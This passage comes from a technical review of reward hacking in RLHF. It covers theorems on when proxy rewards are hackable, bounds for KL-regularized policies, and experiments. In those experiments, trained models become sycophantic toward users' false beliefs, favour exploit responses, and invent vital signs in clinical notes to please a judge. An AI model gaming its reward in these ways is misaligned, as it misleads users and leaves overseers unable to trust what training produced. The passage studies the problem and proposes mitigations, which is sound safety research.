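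Their main theorem is that, on any set of policies with room to move a little in every direction, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because expected reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action. Unless two linear functions increase in the same direction, some small step raises one and lowers the other. Restricting the set to policies close to the proxy's optimum does not avoid this result, because those policies also have room to move in every direction.

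One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but hackable if the robot can choose at random. Always cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic 90 percent of the time, lowers the proxy reward to 0.9 but raises the true reward to 1.9. Language models sample their responses, so the case with random choice, where the proxy is hackable, applies to them.

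Partial response can still matter because it restricts the set of policies. Logit policies with the same scores and reference policy form a curve, so they vary along only one dimension. In the three-response example, proxy and true reward rise together until β reaches about 1.18, so the proxy is unhackable on the curve up to that point. It is also unhackable on best-of-n policies with n up to 27. Training that leaves the logit path can reach other policies, where the proxy is no longer guaranteed to be unhackable.

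Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Their definition also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which optimization is unlikely to find. The theorem implies that one can almost never rule out hacking from the rewards alone, but it does not establish how likely hacking is.

### How much optimization each claim needs

In the three-response example, the covariance of proxy and true reward under the reference policy is +0.074, so weak optimization raises the true reward, but full optimization lowers it to −5.

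| Claim | Optimization it needs | In the three-response example |
|---|---|---|
| The policy falls short of the ideal | None | True reward is below the maximum of 1 at every β |
| Training favors the overrated response | Any amount, if that response has the highest score | The exploit becomes more likely as soon as training starts |
| The policy ends worse than it started | Depends on the reference policy | True reward is below its starting value once β is below 0.78 |

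Optimization has to be strong to cause net harm here only because the exploit is rare under the reference policy. If that policy gave the exploit 1 percent of the time and the good response 9 percent of the time, the covariance would be −0.065, and even the weakest optimization would lower the true reward.

### Results proved for regularized policies

Some theorems do not need full optimization in the first place. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study how KL-regularized training changes the frequency of a trait, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. They prove that at every β the frequency changes by

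Cov( trait, exp( r/β ) ) / Z,

where the covariance is under the reference policy and r is the proxy reward. (They write β for its inverse.) The trait becomes more common exactly when exp(r/β) is higher on average among the responses that have it. Under weak optimization this reduces to comparing average scores. Under strong optimization, a few very high scores can dominate and reverse the direction.

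This happens to the good response in the three-response example. It scores 1, while the other responses average 0.003, so weak optimization makes it more common. Below β ≈ 0.30 it is less common than before training, because probability has shifted to the exploit.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on real reward models, using questions in which the user states a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others. A biased reward model therefore changes behavior in a predictable direction well before full optimization.

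They also derive the smallest correction that keeps the trait at its reference frequency, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the score of every response with the trait. In the three-response example at β = 1, subtracting 2.84 from the exploit's score keeps its probability at 0.1 percent and raises the true reward from 0.142 to 0.225. In practice, the correction requires a reliable detector for the trait, and optimization could exploit the detector's errors too.

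*Wrong the Same Way* proves that when hacks and correct answers earn the same reward, stronger optimization does not increase the share of hacks among accepted answers, because equally scored responses keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy.

Other results compare a trained policy directly with its starting point. *Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking as ending with a lower true reward than the base policy, and proves a lower limit on the change in true reward for any policy that gives only responses the base policy can give. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a tighter version:

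gain in true reward ≥ ρ G − √(1 − ρ²) × √( χ² − G² ).

G is the gain in proxy reward, ρ is the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence without the factor of ½. Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy.

To see why, we can split the true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a part uncorrelated with it. The first part contributes ρG, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much the policy can lose on the second.

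In the three-response example at β = 2, the bound guarantees a gain of 0.038, which equals the actual gain. With only three responses, the uncorrelated part can take only one form, up to its sign. But to compute the bound, a developer would have to know that ρ is 0.70. A few hundred reference samples without an exploit would suggest that ρ is 1, and the bound would then wrongly imply that the whole proxy gain is real.

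*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves regret bounds that hold even when the learner's reward model cannot represent the true reward. The bounds include an explicit term for this misfit. Extending them to heavy-tailed errors remains an open problem.

### Small error, large regret

A reward model can be almost perfectly accurate on the reference policy's responses and still lead a regularized policy badly astray. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyze a simple case. Harmful responses have a true reward of −1 but score γ, and all others have a true reward and a score of 0. If the harmful ones have total reference probability p, the root-mean-square error is (1 + γ)√p. After training, the odds of a harmful response are

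p/(1 − p) × exp( γ/β ).

With γ = 1 and β = 0.1, half of the trained policy's responses are harmful if p is about one in 22,000. The root-mean-square error is then only 0.013, but the trained policy's penalized objective under the true reward is 0.93 below the optimum.

Depending on the reference policy, a reward model can pass an accuracy test and still produce a mostly harmful policy. Suppose a developer accepts any reward model with a mean squared error below 0.001. The reward model would fail if the reference policy gave harmful responses more than once in 4,000 samples. If it gave them less than once in 22,000, they would make up less than half of the trained policy's output. Between these two frequencies, the reward model passes and the trained policy is mostly harmful. A general-purpose language model produces so many kinds of text that some harmful kind may well fall in this range.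 Raising β above about 0.12 eliminates the range when γ is 1, but larger errors in the scores bring it back.

Dandapanthula and colleagues also prove a general bound. If the developer measures the reward model's errors on some set of labeled responses, the regret in the penalized objective is at most

C × (variance of the errors) / (2β).

C is the largest factor, over all blends of the proxy and true rewards, by which training could make a response more common than it is among the labeled responses. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, the variance under the reference policy is 0.064, but training makes the exploit 198 times as likely. The bound on regret is 12.7, and the actual regret is 1.48.

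They therefore recommend choosing responses to label so that C stays small. Their method, envelope sampling, favors responses that could become common if the reward model's scores were off by a limited amount. They tested it on trivia questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. The untrained model was wrong 3.1 percent of the time, while the logit policy trained on a judge that favored agreement was wrong 37.7 percent of the time at β = 0.25. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's own answers left the error rate above 33 percent. Using 256 labels on answers chosen by envelope sampling instead lowered it to 2.1 percent.

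### Limits or worst cases

One can read the full-response theorems as limits that stronger optimizers approach. For a fixed reward model, this is mathematically correct for logit policies, which approach a full best response as β goes to zero. On this reading, today's partial response delays the outcome, which better optimization will eventually produce. Some developers train without a KL penalty, which makes this reading more plausible.

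Ordinary training can also do net harm long before it reaches the limit. In another experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues, a language model learned to write clinical notes for a judge that rewarded completeness. The researchers first revised the judge using eight labeled notes from the untrained model. After 128 updates, the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs had risen from 1.6 to 19.8 percent, and average quality, as scored by a stronger language model, had fallen from 0.651 to 0.563. When they instead revised the judge using notes from envelope sampling, the share fell to 1.0 percent and quality rose slightly, to 0.658.

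On the other reading, the theorems describe worst cases that practical training does not reach. In the RLHF experiment of *Correlated Proxies*, the base policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without regularization lowered it to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with a chi-squared penalty to 16.94. Both penalty results use the coefficients that gave the highest true reward. Developers usually cannot observe true reward, so these results show only that a safe setting existed.

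The true reward does not always decline, even when optimization continues to the end. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran 30,400 experiments in small simulated environments, with randomly generated rewards and increasingly weak regularization. The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3 percent of them. That count includes runs that still ended above their starting point, so net harm was probably rarer. But random rewards may not resemble the errors of a learned reward model.

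Experiments that hold the reward model fixed and strengthen the optimizer could help decide between the readings. They would support the limit reading if true reward fell below the starting policy's at settings developers use, and if larger policies or longer runs reached that point sooner. They would support the worst-case reading if runs tuned without access to the true reward regularly ended above their starting point, and continued to do so as optimizers improved.

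Developers also improve their reward models, so researchers should repeat the comparison for each new pair of policy and reward model. If better reward models raise the turning point faster than developers increase optimization, full-response theorems will remain a poor guide to practice. Wang and Huang conjecture the opposite for very capable agents, whose outputs may become so complex that evaluation covers less of what matters. They offer only a partial argument, but researchers could test the conjecture by checking whether the same evaluators miss more errors in the work of more capable models.
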